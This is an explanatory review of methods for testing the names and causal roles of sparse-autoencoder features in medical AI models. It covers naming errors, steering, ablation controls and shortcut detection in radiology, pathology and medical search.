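In a hypothetical case, a chest X-ray model has a feature that responds to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to remove fluid or air from around the lung. The ten images that activate it most all show a drain and some remaining fluid, called a pleural effusion, which all ten reports mention. A language model names the feature "pleural effusion", which correctly describes all ten images but not what the feature responds to.

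This mistake could pass the tests above. In a ranking test, "pleural effusion" would easily beat names such as "calcified aorta" and "curved spine". In a detection test, suppose 27 of the 30 activating images show an effusion along with the drain, while nine of the 30 random images that don't activate the feature show an effusion and none shows a drain. A judge who read every X-ray correctly would get 27 right in the first group and 21 in the second, an accuracy of 80%. Only one of the 21 names in the study by Renzulli and colleagues scored higher.

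To expose the mistake, the developer needs images that show a drain or an effusion but not both. For example, 30 could show a drain without an effusion, perhaps from patients treated for a collapsed lung, and 30 could show an effusion without a drain. The feature would be active only on the first 30, so "chest drain" would predict its activity correctly on all 60 images and "pleural effusion" on none. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using difficult comparison cases like these to improve automated naming.

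The developer might not suspect drains, but the 12 errors in the ordinary detection test are a good place to start. Three are images with drains but no effusion, and nine are images with effusions on which the feature did not activate. A radiologist who compared those nine with the top images would probably notice that the nine had no drains.

If a feature that detects chest drains were misnamed "pleural effusion", a system like SAE-Rad could write incorrect reports. A patient with an untreated effusion usually has no drain, so the feature would not activate and the report might omit the fluid. The report might also say that fluid was still present after a drain had removed it.

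Real features may well combine findings and devices. Four of the 21 best names in the study by Renzulli and colleagues pair a disease with a tube, line or implanted device. One describes a collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place". Without images that show the disease or the equipment alone, it is hard to tell whether the feature tracks one of them or the combination.

### What happens when a feature gets stronger

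Another way to check a feature's name is to strengthen the feature and see whether the model's output changes as the name predicts. Bouzid and colleagues did this with 67 features, most of which had names scoring above 0.85. While MAIRA-2 generated each report, they added ten times the feature's direction to the model's activations at every token. GPT-4o then compared the new report with the original and scored changes related to the name separately from all other changes.

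The results were mostly poor. For the best feature, just 11.3% of the reports changed only in the intended way. Across all features, about 35% of the reports did not change. Strengthening the feature for pleural effusions produced both intended and unintended changes in 27.4% of reports. In one of these, MAIRA-2 added a small effusion that the original report had ruled out. It also described a possible infection as more likely to be atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air.

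One hope was that developers could use this method to stop MAIRA-2 from inventing phone calls to physicians. The SAE found a feature named for notifying someone by telephone, and the name scored 0.86. But strengthening the feature changed more than half of the reports in unrelated ways and had almost none of the intended effect. In one report, MAIRA-2 added a pneumothorax and an effusion but no phone call. To prevent invented calls, a developer would need to weaken the feature, and features that responded poorly to one kind of change generally responded poorly to the other.

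Poor steering results don't necessarily mean the names are wrong. Applying the same change at every token is crude, and strengthening an effusion feature should change nothing if the report already describes effusions on both sides. Even so, Bouzid and colleagues found no strong link between a name's score and how well steering worked. A name can help predict where a feature will be active without predicting how that feature affects MAIRA-2's output.

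### Medical search, where the features do the ranking

Bouchacourt and Brison avoid part of this problem by making the features do the work. A medical search engine turns a question and a large set of passages into embeddings, then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs on such embeddings, with an extra term in the loss that pulls questions towards their relevant passages. They then ranked passages using only the SAE's features. Once each list of strengths *z* has length 1, the similarity between question *q* and passage *c* is

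$$\mathrm{sim}(q,c) = \sum_i z_{q,i}\, z_{c,i}$$

Each feature's contribution to the score is therefore exact. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the top passage scored about 0.77. The "quality of life" feature contributed 0.581 × 0.514, or about 0.30, and "kidney stones" contributed about 0.24. These contributions are by construction a faithful account of the ranking, but they don't explain how the text model produced the embeddings.

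The same breakdown can explain a mistake. Another question was which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, helped by features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance. The passage with the answer ranked only 23rd. It mentioned the tests without using words like "laboratory" or "monitoring", so two of those features stayed at zero. The "infant health" feature favoured the right passage, but the other three outweighed it. This would show a developer which features to look at.

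This transparency can make ranking worse. With 64 active features and one of the three text models, the ranking score rose from 53.1 to 57.1 on the collection that supplied the training data but fell on all five others, in one case from 38.2 to 31.9. Allowing more active features generally reduced the loss.

The names still need testing. MedGemma wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict whether the feature would be active on new texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on the original collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the others. A list of characteristic words, chosen by a standard formula without a language model, did equally well on the original collection. The descriptions of SAE features did better than those of raw embedding dimensions on every collection.

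Five medical experts also tried the prediction task. Each read 30 descriptions, each paired with one passage, and judged whether the feature would be active on it. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30. Of the five studies, only this one had medical experts test the names themselves. However, the 30 features came from the 60 with the best automated scores, so the result applies to the best names, while a clinician using the search engine would also see names with lower scores.

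One of those appears in the kidney-stone example, where the fourth feature listed is named "pandemic impact", although neither the question nor the quoted part of the top passage mentions a pandemic. The feature probably responds to the impact of many things on people's lives, and its top texts happened to be about a pandemic. The wrong name does little harm here because the feature contributes only about 0.03 to the similarity. The experts would have caught this name in their test only if the feature had been among the 30 and its passage had been about something other than a pandemic.

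## Testing whether a model relies on the named features

A feature can have an accurate name without affecting the model's output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes this point about a small artificial network whose true features were known. Even when every direction the SAE learned matched a true feature, that match was only a correlation.

Ablating a feature tests whether the model uses it as its name suggests. If a chest X-ray model uses its "pleural effusion" feature to report effusions, removing the feature should make the model report fewer of them and leave its other findings much as they were. If nothing changes, either the model doesn't use the feature or it gets the same evidence elsewhere.

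### Removing one feature and nothing else

The simplest method is to run the activation through the SAE, set one feature's strength to zero, and pass the decoded result to the rest of the model. This removes the feature but also adds error, because an SAE never reconstructs the activation perfectly. For example, if the original activation gives a score of 2.3, the full reconstruction gives 1.9, and the reconstruction without the feature gives 1.7, then removing the feature seems to lower the score by 0.6, but 0.4 of that drop comes from reconstruction error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that these errors can harm a language model's performance as much as cutting its pretraining compute by 90%.

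A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting only the feature's own contribution from the original activation:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) intervene on language models in a way that leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The alternative is to measure the reconstruction's effect separately. Sharma (2026) did this for an aircraft recognition model in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, and also compared removing eight chosen features with removing random ones. Sharma concluded that the evidence for a type of aircraft is often spread over several features and several parts of the picture.

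Zero is a natural replacement value for a feature that is usually inactive, but it is abnormal for one that is active on nearly every image. The model may then react to the abnormal value rather than to the missing information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors substituting an average value, or the value from another input. This removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what they share.

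### Ruling out general damage

Removing any large part of an activation may disturb a model, so the drop in performance after removing the named features has to be compared with the drop after removing random ones. The random features have to match the named ones in number, in how often they fire and, ideally, in how strongly. Most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given image, so removing a few unmatched random features would often change nothing, and almost any named set would look important by comparison.

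*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests the effect of removing features that respond to a single word or word fragment in a small language model. The study compared each feature with five others from the same dictionary, matched on strength and measured at the same positions in the text. Removing the single-word features did more damage than removing their controls, even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so their effect didn't come from strength alone.

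A test can also measure how much removing a feature changes outputs that should stay the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides the change in the intended output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the removal did only general damage.

Developers also have to decide which features to remove, and the most active ones may be a poor choice. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a language model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked the features by a statistic that relates activations to the model's answers. Removing the top feature hardly changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much.

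They picked that example after seeing the results, but their broader tests on four model-SAE pairs support the same conclusion. Where removing a feature had an effect, an estimate from the model's gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation. Predictions from a linear fit between activations and outputs were right in only 17% to 35% of cases. One possible reason is that the linear fit used the feature's strength only at the end of the prompt, while the ablation removed the feature throughout.

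### Ten features in a mammography model

Nakka applied ablation to Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, which contains about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, labelled for masses and suspicious calcifications. Nakka trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the final layer of a version of the model fine-tuned to detect calcifications. To save computation, he used the same SAE for the mass detector and for the versions that had not been fine-tuned. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the AUC by less than 2% in each case.

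Nakka then ranked the features by their mean activation, separately for images with and without the finding. When he kept the top ten from each list (between 10 and 20 features, depending on the overlap) and set the other features to zero, several of the models recovered nearly their full AUC. When he removed the top features instead, the AUC dropped sharply once more than ten were gone. He concludes that the model relies heavily on a small set of features aligned with the clinical concept.

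The sharp drop in AUC shows that some of the removed features helped the classifier separate positive images from negative ones. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so if the classifier is linear, removing a feature that is equally strong in every image leaves the AUC unchanged.

Nakka reports no comparison with random features of matching activity. The paper ranks features by mean activation, so if the top ones supply half of the total activation in a typical image, removing them takes away half of the SAE's signal, whatever they represent. The ranking also doesn't separate clinical evidence from anything else that is strongly active, and it includes a feature for a background region. The experiment removes features in groups, so it can't show which features in a group matter.

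Nakka could probably have ranked the features more informatively and with less computation. The SAE sits at the end of the image model, just before the classifier. If the classifier only averages over the image and applies a set of weights, the calculation from the invented mammography case would show directly which of the ten features raise the score, which lower it, and which have no effect.

Nakka also checked whether the leading features are active inside the annotated region. He writes that seven of the top ten calcification features are strongly active there and that the mass features align only weakly, but his measurements suggest otherwise. He drew a box around the most active 5% of each feature's map and scored its overlap with the annotated box using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. In the fine-tuned models, the four highest-ranked mass features score between 0.286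 and 0.316. The best calcification feature scores 0.278, and three of the top four score less than 0.01. The average over all ten features is 0.168 for masses and 0.107 for calcifications.

The text and the scores may differ because the text describes heatmaps of example images, while the scores summarise many images. The scoring may also understate how well calcification features align, because calcifications can be tiny and a box around 5% of the image can be far too large even when it is centred correctly. Either way, the scores don't support the claim that calcification features are better aligned than mass features.

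The models without fine-tuning average much lower, about 0.03 for both findings. Nakka takes this as a sign that those models often rely on irrelevant background. However, the SAE learned its features from a different version of the model, so they may fit these versions less well. Either way, a feature's location is only weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

### A grading system designed for removal

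The most thorough test so far in medical imaging comes from the Gleason grading system that Zafeiriou and colleagues described in November 2026. The system takes activations from UNI2-h, a pathology foundation model, for squares of tissue 32 micrometres across. A Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE represents each activation using 2,048 features, about 48 of them active at once. A grading network then uses the strengths of all 2,048 features to predict which Gleason patterns are present in each square.

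Zafeiriou and colleagues' naming method differs from the automated ones because pathologists' annotations shape the features. After training the SAE on 4,048 biopsy slides, they continued training it on 812 small tissue samples, on each of which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands. For each structure, an added layer was trained to predict from the features what share of the three pathologists had marked each square. A penalty limited how many features the layer could use, and the researchers named the features it kept after the structure.

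This produced 69 named features for six structures. There are 24 for cribriform glands, 17 for poorly formed and fused glands, 16 for well-formed glands, 15 for cords of cells, 12 for solid groups and five for comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue inside a tumour. The numbers add up to more than 69 because some structures share features. The other 1,979 features have no names, but the grading network can use them too. In a concept bottleneck model, it could use only the named concepts.

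The grading network takes the features directly as input, so they don't have to be decoded back into an activation, and removing one adds no reconstruction error. Any information the SAE lost was never available to the grading network. On test slides from the hospital that supplied the training data, overlap with the reference grading (on a scale from 0 to 1) was slightly lower for a network using the features (0.728) than for the same network using the original activations (0.742). On slides from another hospital, the version with features did better on patterns 4 and 5.

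For the ablation, Zafeiriou and colleagues set one pattern's named features to zero and counted how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. They repeated this with 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched to the named ones in number and in how often they fire. They tested the random sets on 100 of the 506 test slides, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls, 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
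|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

For each pattern, removing the named set reduced the calls more than removing any random set. With only 20 random sets, a named set would rank first by chance one time in 21, so the size of the gap is stronger evidence than the rank.

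However, the random sets were not matched to the named features on activation strength. The named features are 3.4% of the dictionary but carry a median of 42% of the total activation in tumour tissue. A random set that fires equally often may carry much less, so removing it could disturb the network less. Strength alone is unlikely to explain the results, because general damage should lower the calls for every pattern, but removing the features for well-formed glands eliminated the calls for pattern 3 and raised those for patterns 4 and 5. Controls matched on strength would still show how much of each drop is specific to the named structures.

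### Why half of the pattern 4 calls survive

Pattern 4 covers a wider range of structures than the other two patterns, and the named features leave some of them out. Glomeruloid glands, for example, have no named features because too few squares were marked by at least two pathologists. Zafeiriou and colleagues conclude that part of the network's evidence for pattern 4 lies in unnamed features.

Some of that evidence may concern structures that do have names. The map for poorly formed and fused glands, which adds up the strengths of the named features in each square, agrees with the pathologists less well than most of the other maps (an AUC of 0.759, against 0.899 for cribriform glands), so unnamed features may also respond to these glands. Removing features can't show whether the unnamed ones respond to a structure nobody named or duplicate the evidence for a named one.

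The two named sets also overlap in their effects. Removing the cribriform set alone eliminates 32% of the pattern 4 calls, and removing the poorly formed set alone eliminates 33%, but removing both eliminates 49% rather than the sum of 65%. Many calls apparently need evidence from both sets, so the percentages for single sets can't be read as shares of the evidence.

A map of named features can therefore give a pathologist only part of the reason for a pattern 4 grade. The map may show cribriform glands in a region that the network would have graded pattern 4 without them. Naming the remaining evidence would take more annotated tissue, and Zafeiriou and colleagues expect the same method could then add the missing structures.

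### Tissue that no slide contains

Removing the 16 features for well-formed glands raised pattern 4 calls by 52% and pattern 5 calls by 19%. In many networks, class probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one automatically raises the others. This network gives each pattern an independent probability, so it must have learned to treat well-formed glands as evidence against the higher patterns. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest that the network assigns a higher pattern when evidence for pattern 3 is missing.

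That would be sensible if the tissue had really changed. But when a real gland stops being well formed, it changes in other ways too. It may fuse with its neighbours or lose its central opening, and other features would become active. Ablation removes the feature for well-formedness but leaves all the others as they were in the well-formed gland. No real slide would produce this combination, and the network never saw it in training, so its response may be a poor guide to how it would grade a real gland of a different shape.

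The same caution applies when a pathologist removes features on a single slide. In one of the paper's examples, removing the cribriform features lowers the probability of pattern 4 by 0.61 in an outlined region. This is good evidence that the network relied on those features there, but it doesn't mean the probability would fall by 0.61 if the patient's tissue had no cribriform glands.

### The map and the grade can disagree

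Another result from Zafeiriou and colleagues shows why the maps need the removal test. They compared the combined map for pattern 5 with the grading network's own output on 101 small tissue samples that neither was trained on. Measured against six pathologists, the map had an AUROC of 0.846 to 0.919, and the network 0.670 to 0.896. On another 143 samples the gap was wider, with 0.915 to 0.980 for the map and 0.599 to 0.689 for the network.

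The paper presents this as a success for the named features, and the map does detect pattern 5 well. But it doesn't reliably explain the grade. The network takes the map's features as input, yet on this kind of sample its grade often doesn't reflect them, probably because it was trained to grade biopsies. A pathologist could therefore see a correct map of pattern 5 beside a grade that doesn't account for it. The map might still help her, but it wouldn't show how the network reached its grade. The strong removal results come from biopsies and don't show that the network relies on the same features to the same degree on other kinds of tissue sample.

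### Seven training runs and three scanners

Because dictionaries change with the seed, Zafeiriou and colleagues ran the naming step seven times, four times from the same SAE and three times from SAEs trained independently. The AUROC varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six maps. For the comedonecrosis map, which has only five features, it ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. The annotations probably account for much of the stability of the other five maps, because every run has to reproduce the same outlines even if it uses different features.

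The seven runs tested only the maps, so it is unknown whether repeating the removals in another run would again lose 49% of its pattern 4 calls, or 30% or 70%. Testing this would require training a new grading network for each new SAE, because the network works with only one particular dictionary. The result would then describe a different product.

Other research suggests that ablation results often depend on the seed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs on the same layer of a general image model in each of three settings. Li paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in every other SAE, then removed the two features separately and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs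 passed, and none did when Li shuffled the pairs or used an SAE with random directions.

Two features with similar directions can fail this test because they are active on different parts of an image. A developer can screen for such failures by comparing what each feature adds to the activations, without running the rest of the model. Li devised this shortcut after seeing the main results, and it was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first round of testing. Features trained on pathologists' outlines may well be more repeatable than Li's, which were trained without labels.

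Changing the scanner had a clearer effect on the grading system. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested it on 339 biopsies from 185 patients, which a hospital had scanned on machines from Leica, Grundium and Hamamatsu. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the Leica scans, the system's agreement with three pathologists was 0.746 to 0.804, close to the pathologists' agreement with one another (0.751 to 0.836). On the Hamamatsu scans, it was 0.634 to 0.729. The system put one biopsy in the highest of five grade groups on the Leica scan, as all three pathologists did, but in the second-highest on the Hamamatsu scan.

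The loss could not be detected from the SAE's fit, because its reconstruction error and number of active features were about the same on all three machines. Only the named features' share of the activation in tumour tissue changed, falling from 38% on Leica to 31% on Hamamatsu. The comparison network that reads UNI2-h's activations directly was affected in more of the tests, so Zafeiriou and colleagues suspect that the loss arises in the foundation model, before the SAE.

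### Testing the grading network or the encoder

The removals can't confirm that suspicion because they take place after UNI2-h has processed the tissue. The features are computed from UNI2-h's output, and the grading network uses them to assign a Gleason grade. Zafeiriou and colleagues test only this last step and show that the grade depends on the features. If the "cribriform" features responded partly to a laboratory's stain, the removals would give equally good results, because the network would still rely on those features.

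Testing the earlier links requires other evidence. The cribriform map recognised these glands in biopsies from another hospital without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.849, so it is unlikely to rely purely on a cue specific to the original hospital. This again shows that the features occur with the glands, but it doesn't show how UNI2-h detects them. To examine the encoder, a developer could remove a feature at one of its middle layers and run the remaining layers, as Li did with general image models.

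Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, give an example in which this distinction is easy to miss. They worked with the raw numbers in a chest CT model's embedding, without an SAE. For each of 18 findings, they selected the ten of the 1,152 numbers that best separated scans with the finding from scans without it. A simple classifier that used only those ten did as well as one that used all 1,152. Setting a finding's ten numbers to zero lowered its score about 20 times as much as it lowered the scores for other findings.

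The comparison with other findings is a useful control because it shows that different findings depend on largely different numbers. But the drop in the finding's own score is almost inevitable if the classifier uses those same ten numbers, since setting them to zero removes its input. The experiment tests a classifier that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues built on top of the embedding, and it does not change how the CT model runs.

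### Changing the slide instead of the features

In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) cover the whole chain from image to classification by changing the image. They explain models that classify whole tissue slides, for example as normal or cancerous. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on UNI2-h embeddings of 141 million small tiles from 10,484 slides. To explain why a model classified a slide as normal, the software generates a version that the model classifies as cancerous, so a pathologist can see what had to change.

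The software first finds the feature whose activation differs most between the two classes, giving more weight to the tiles that the slide model relies on most. It then averages the complete SAE codes of the ten tiles that activate this feature most strongly. The result is a prototype *p*, and the software moves the code *z* of each selected tile towards it:

$$z' = (1-s)\,z + s\,p$$

The strength *s* is normally 0.9. The software decodes the new code and blends the result with the tile's original embedding in a ratio of one to nine. A diffusion model generates a new tile from the blend, UNI2-h encodes that tile, and the original slide model scores the whole slide again. The slide model therefore receives features computed from an image, rather than a list of features with some entries deleted.

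Qin and colleagues tested nine kinds of change on 134 slides. Editing about 6% of the tiles made the model classify normal colon slides as cancer with near certainty, while kidney slides needed edits to about 25%. Editing about 1% was enough to change the model's prediction from Gleason pattern 4 to pattern 5. It was harder to change the prediction for head-and-neck cancers from negative to positive for human papillomavirus. The predicted probability of a positive result passed 0.5 only after half of the tiles were edited, and reached about 0.7 when all of them were.

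Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two pathologists assessing each case, and they weren't told how each image had been made. In 55 of 60 assessments, they found the *SCALE* image more plausible than two alternatives. In 58 of 60, they judged that the edited image fitted the intended diagnosis better than the original did. Both results were fairly easy to achieve, because one alternative often produced visible artefacts, the other left seams between tiles, and the original image came from the opposite class. The review therefore supports the claim that the edits look like the intended tissue, but it doesn't show that pathologists would mistake them for real slides.

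The artefacts came from changing one SAE feature at a time, and Qin and colleagues got coherent tissue only by moving the whole code towards the prototype. *SCALE* therefore tests the combined effect of everything the ten prototype tiles have in common, rather than the model's reliance on a single named feature. Those shared properties could include a laboratory's stain as well as the shape of the glands. The diffusion model may also add details that usually accompany such tissue.

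A successful edit also shows what is enough to change the model's answer, which may not be what the model originally relied on. A slide model that detects cancer mainly by an unusual stain might still respond to well-drawn tumour glands. In all nine tests by Qin and colleagues, editing the tiles that the model weights most heavily worked at least as well as editing randomly chosen tiles. Both sets of edits used the same prototype, so the comparison shows where an edit is effective. Testing whether the named tissue pattern is responsible would require moving the same tiles, at the same strength, towards a pattern unrelated to the diagnosis.

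## Using features to find scanner effects and other shortcuts

An SAE can also help a developer look for shortcuts, such as cues from the scanner, the stain or a flaw in slide preparation. The developer has to show both that a feature responds to the cue and that the model's output depends on that feature.

### A background feature in mammograms

In Nakka's mammography SAE, the background feature (15699) is active on images with and without suspicious calcifications, both before and after fine-tuning. Nakka takes this as evidence that even the fine-tuned model relies partly on a confounder.

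A feature that is equally active in both groups can't separate them on its own. Nakka removed features in sets rather than one at a time, so the effect of this one on the score is unknown.

The feature could still cause errors at another hospital. Suppose it has strength 4 on every training image and its direction has a weight of 0.5, so it adds 2 to every score. The classifier learns to offset this constant. At a hospital whose machines produce a different background, the strength falls to 2 and every score drops by 1. An image that would have scored 0.5 (a probability of 62%) now scores −0.5 (38%). The AUC at the new hospital looks normal because the images are still ranked in the same order, but software that raises an alert at 50% would miss the finding.

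Nakka inspected only the ten most active features for each class. A feature that detects a label found on one mammogram in a hundred would have a low average activation, so it probably wouldn't make the list, even if it determined the score whenever the label appeared.

### Removing scanner features from prostate tissue

Witte and colleagues tested removing scanner features on small round samples of prostate tissue, called spots, which they used to predict relapse within five years of surgery. They report 24,588 images in total, but their counts for the six sets add up to 30,315.

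Two of the sets contain the same 8,141 spots, one scanned on an Aperio machine (ScanA) and the other on a 3DHistech machine (ScanB). Because the tissue is identical, any consistent difference between the sets must come from scanning. The foundation model H0-mini turns each patch of a spot into 768 numbers, and an SAE trained on both sets turns those into 3,840 features. The software then averages each feature over the patches in a spot.

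Witte and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell the two machines apart, which gave every feature a weight. They set to zero the *k* features that pointed most strongly to ScanB. Doing the same with the features that pointed to ScanA didn't help consistently. They then trained a linear relapse classifier on ScanA alone and tested it on all six sets. The table shows the AUC multiplied by 100, averaged over five training runs.

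| Set | Original embedding | All SAE features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| ScanB | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Tissue from another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thin slices (1 µm instead of 2.5 µm) | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thick slices (10 µm) | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
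| Average of the two familiar sets | 68.4 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Average of the four unseen sets | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Removing features improves the score on the unseen sets by only 0.75 points. If each pair has one patient who relapsed and one who didn't, the classifier ranks about seven more pairs per thousand correctly. The original model loses about 7 points between the familiar and unseen sets, and removing features recovers about a tenth of that loss. On thin slices, the method did worse than the original embedding.

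The best *k* also depends on the data. Removing 256 features worked best on the familiar sets, where removing 3,500 scored 0.4 points lower. A developer with only familiar data would therefore choose 256, which averaged 0.4 points below the original embedding on the unseen sets. Of the 13 values of *k* that Witte and colleagues tried, only 3,000 and 3,500 beat the original embedding on the unseen sets, and they used the results on those same sets to identify 3,500 as the best.

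Removing scanner effects is a doubtful explanation for the gain. All four unseen sets came from the same model of scanner as ScanA, so features that identify ScanB's scanner are not an obvious source of error. The gain could also come from reduced overfitting, since removing 3,500 features leaves the relapse classifier with only 340. Testing relapse predictions after removing 3,500 random features would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this.

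It does report them for the Domain Robustness Index, which compares how strongly relapse and acquisition set shape the embedding:

$$\mathrm{DoRI} = \frac{\bar{y} - E_y}{E_y} - \frac{\bar{d} - E_d}{E_d}$$

For each spot, the software finds the 20 spots with the most similar embeddings. Here $\bar{y}$ is the average fraction of these neighbours with the same relapse outcome, and $\bar{d}$ is the average fraction from the same set. $E_y$ and $E_d$ are the fractions expected by chance, both 0.5 for two outcomes and two sets. If 12 of the 20 neighbours have the same outcome and 16 come from the same scanner, the index is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If removing features reduces the number from the same scanner to 12, the index rises to 0.

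Removing features in order of their scanner weight consistently raised the index, while removing random ones changed it little until about 1,024 were gone. This is good evidence that the top-ranked features carry information about the scanner. But a higher index does not necessarily mean better predictions. With 1,024 scanner features removed, the average AUC on the unseen sets was 60.2, the lowest for any *k*.

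### When people choose the features

A pathologist can also help decide which features to remove. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoMIL, a system whose classifier looks for cancer in lymph nodes or prostate biopsies using only an SAE's features. Only 74 of the SAE's 2,048 features were ever active across 7.7 million patches. Sun and colleagues had people review every active feature, which few dictionaries are small enough to allow.

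Sun and colleagues found five features that responded to artefacts. In the prostate model, three of the ten features that contributed most had no diagnostic meaning and responded to blurred areas or the edges of the tissue. They set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on lymph nodes rose from 90.7% to 92.6%, while the AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.913. On prostate biopsies, accuracy stayed at 91.6% and the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964.

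The classifier evidently does not need these features. It is unclear whether it would now work better on slides from elsewhere, because the test slides came from the same two collections, where any link between blur and diagnosis would probably still hold.

Sun and colleagues remove a feature by setting it to zero before the attention step, which is more thorough than reading a list of contributions. ProtoMIL uses the features to compute an attention score for each patch, then adds up the weighted patches. A blur feature could therefore direct attention to a patch while contributing almost nothing to the sum. Setting the feature to zero before the attention step removes both effects.

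Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, deliberately built a shortcut and tried to remove it. They trained an SAE with 40,960 features on the pathology model Virchow2's embeddings of more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. Two pathologists named features by looking at the patches that activated them most. For subtler features, they also looked at generated images in which the feature grew stronger. Kim and colleagues identified five features for tissue folds, a common preparation flaw.

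They trained a tumour classifier on images in which folds tended to appear with normal tissue, then tested it on images in which folds appeared with tumours. Its sensitivity, the share of tumours it detected, was 0.990 on images with the original bias but 0.612 on the reversed ones. Setting the five features for folds to zero raised sensitivity on the reversed images to 0.950 without retraining.

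This recovers about nine-tenths of the loss, a far larger effect than Witte and colleagues found. But the task was easier, because folds are visible and the researchers knew that folds were the problem. Sensitivity also reflects only missed tumours, not false alarms. The classifier may have learned that flat tissue suggests a tumour, and removing the fold features can't correct the resulting false alarms because those features are normally inactive on flat tissue.

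Kim and colleagues also audited a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, without planting a shortcut. They ranked features by their estimated influence on the output. Removing the top five changed the prediction from tumour to normal in over 80% of 1,000 images. The top two responded to cancer cells and to a mixture of cancer cells and lymphocytes, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the model uses established signs of the disease. The result is encouraging, but a shortcut that affects only a few slides might not rank near the top.

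Unfamiliar features are harder to judge. In a model that predicts mutations in the gene *EGFR* from lung cancer slides, the two leading features responded to hobnailing, in which tumour cells bulge into the opening of a gland. Kim and colleagues describe this as a previously unrecognised marker of the mutation. The features' correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33 in 530 patients. Hobnailing might be a real sign of the mutation, or it might be associated with another difference between the patients, such as smoking history. Kim and colleagues say the finding needs testing in independent groups of patients.

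### A shortcut in the wording of a question

Models that answer questions about images can also rely on the wording of the question. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings with the same meaning. Rewording reversed 3% to 37% of yes-or-no answers, depending on the model.

They investigated one of the models, MedGemma 4B, using an existing SAE for the Gemma language models it is built on. In 158 cases where the answer had changed, they compared the features active at layer 17 for the two wordings. Feature 3818, which responds to formal language, was consistently among those that changed most. Its strength was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" but 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so it doesn't simply detect the word "evidence". When it is active, MedGemma is more likely to answer no.

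Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the effect of feature 3818 by subtracting its change from the activation for the reworded question. On average, this reversed 45% of the shift in the model's preference between yes and no, and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. When they removed the feature for a larger set of 4,407 questions, the rate of changed answers fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Removing random features had no effect.

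Few medical studies connect a feature to a failure this thoroughly, but a much simpler method did almost as well. Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" lowered the rate to 12.4%, with an accuracy of 77.6%. Per thousand questions, removing the feature prevents 48 changes but loses 13 correct answers, while rewriting prevents 32 and loses six. A hospital could rewrite the questions without access to the model's internals.

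Sadanandan and Behzadan found a potentially more serious problem without using an SAE. When they replaced each X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger MedGemma 27B gave the same answer 85% of the time. Substituting another patient's X-ray changed only 19.6% of its answers. Some answers would match anyway if most of the correct answers were the same, but the model seems to ignore the image often. That may also be why rewording the question affected it less than it affected the smaller model. A developer who measured only consistency across rewordings would have preferred the model that used the X-ray less.

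### Simpler ways to look

Testing performance separately for each scanner, hospital or patient group also needs no access to the model's internals. In Witte and colleagues' data, it would have revealed a drop from 68.2 to 58.2 on thick slices before anyone trained an SAE. It also exposed the scanner problem in Zafeiriou and colleagues' Gleason grading system, which the SAE's reconstruction error had not revealed. In 24 comparisons of slide-level accuracy for each new scanner, 22 of the Grundium results were within 0.03 of the Leica result, but only seven of the Hamamatsu results were.

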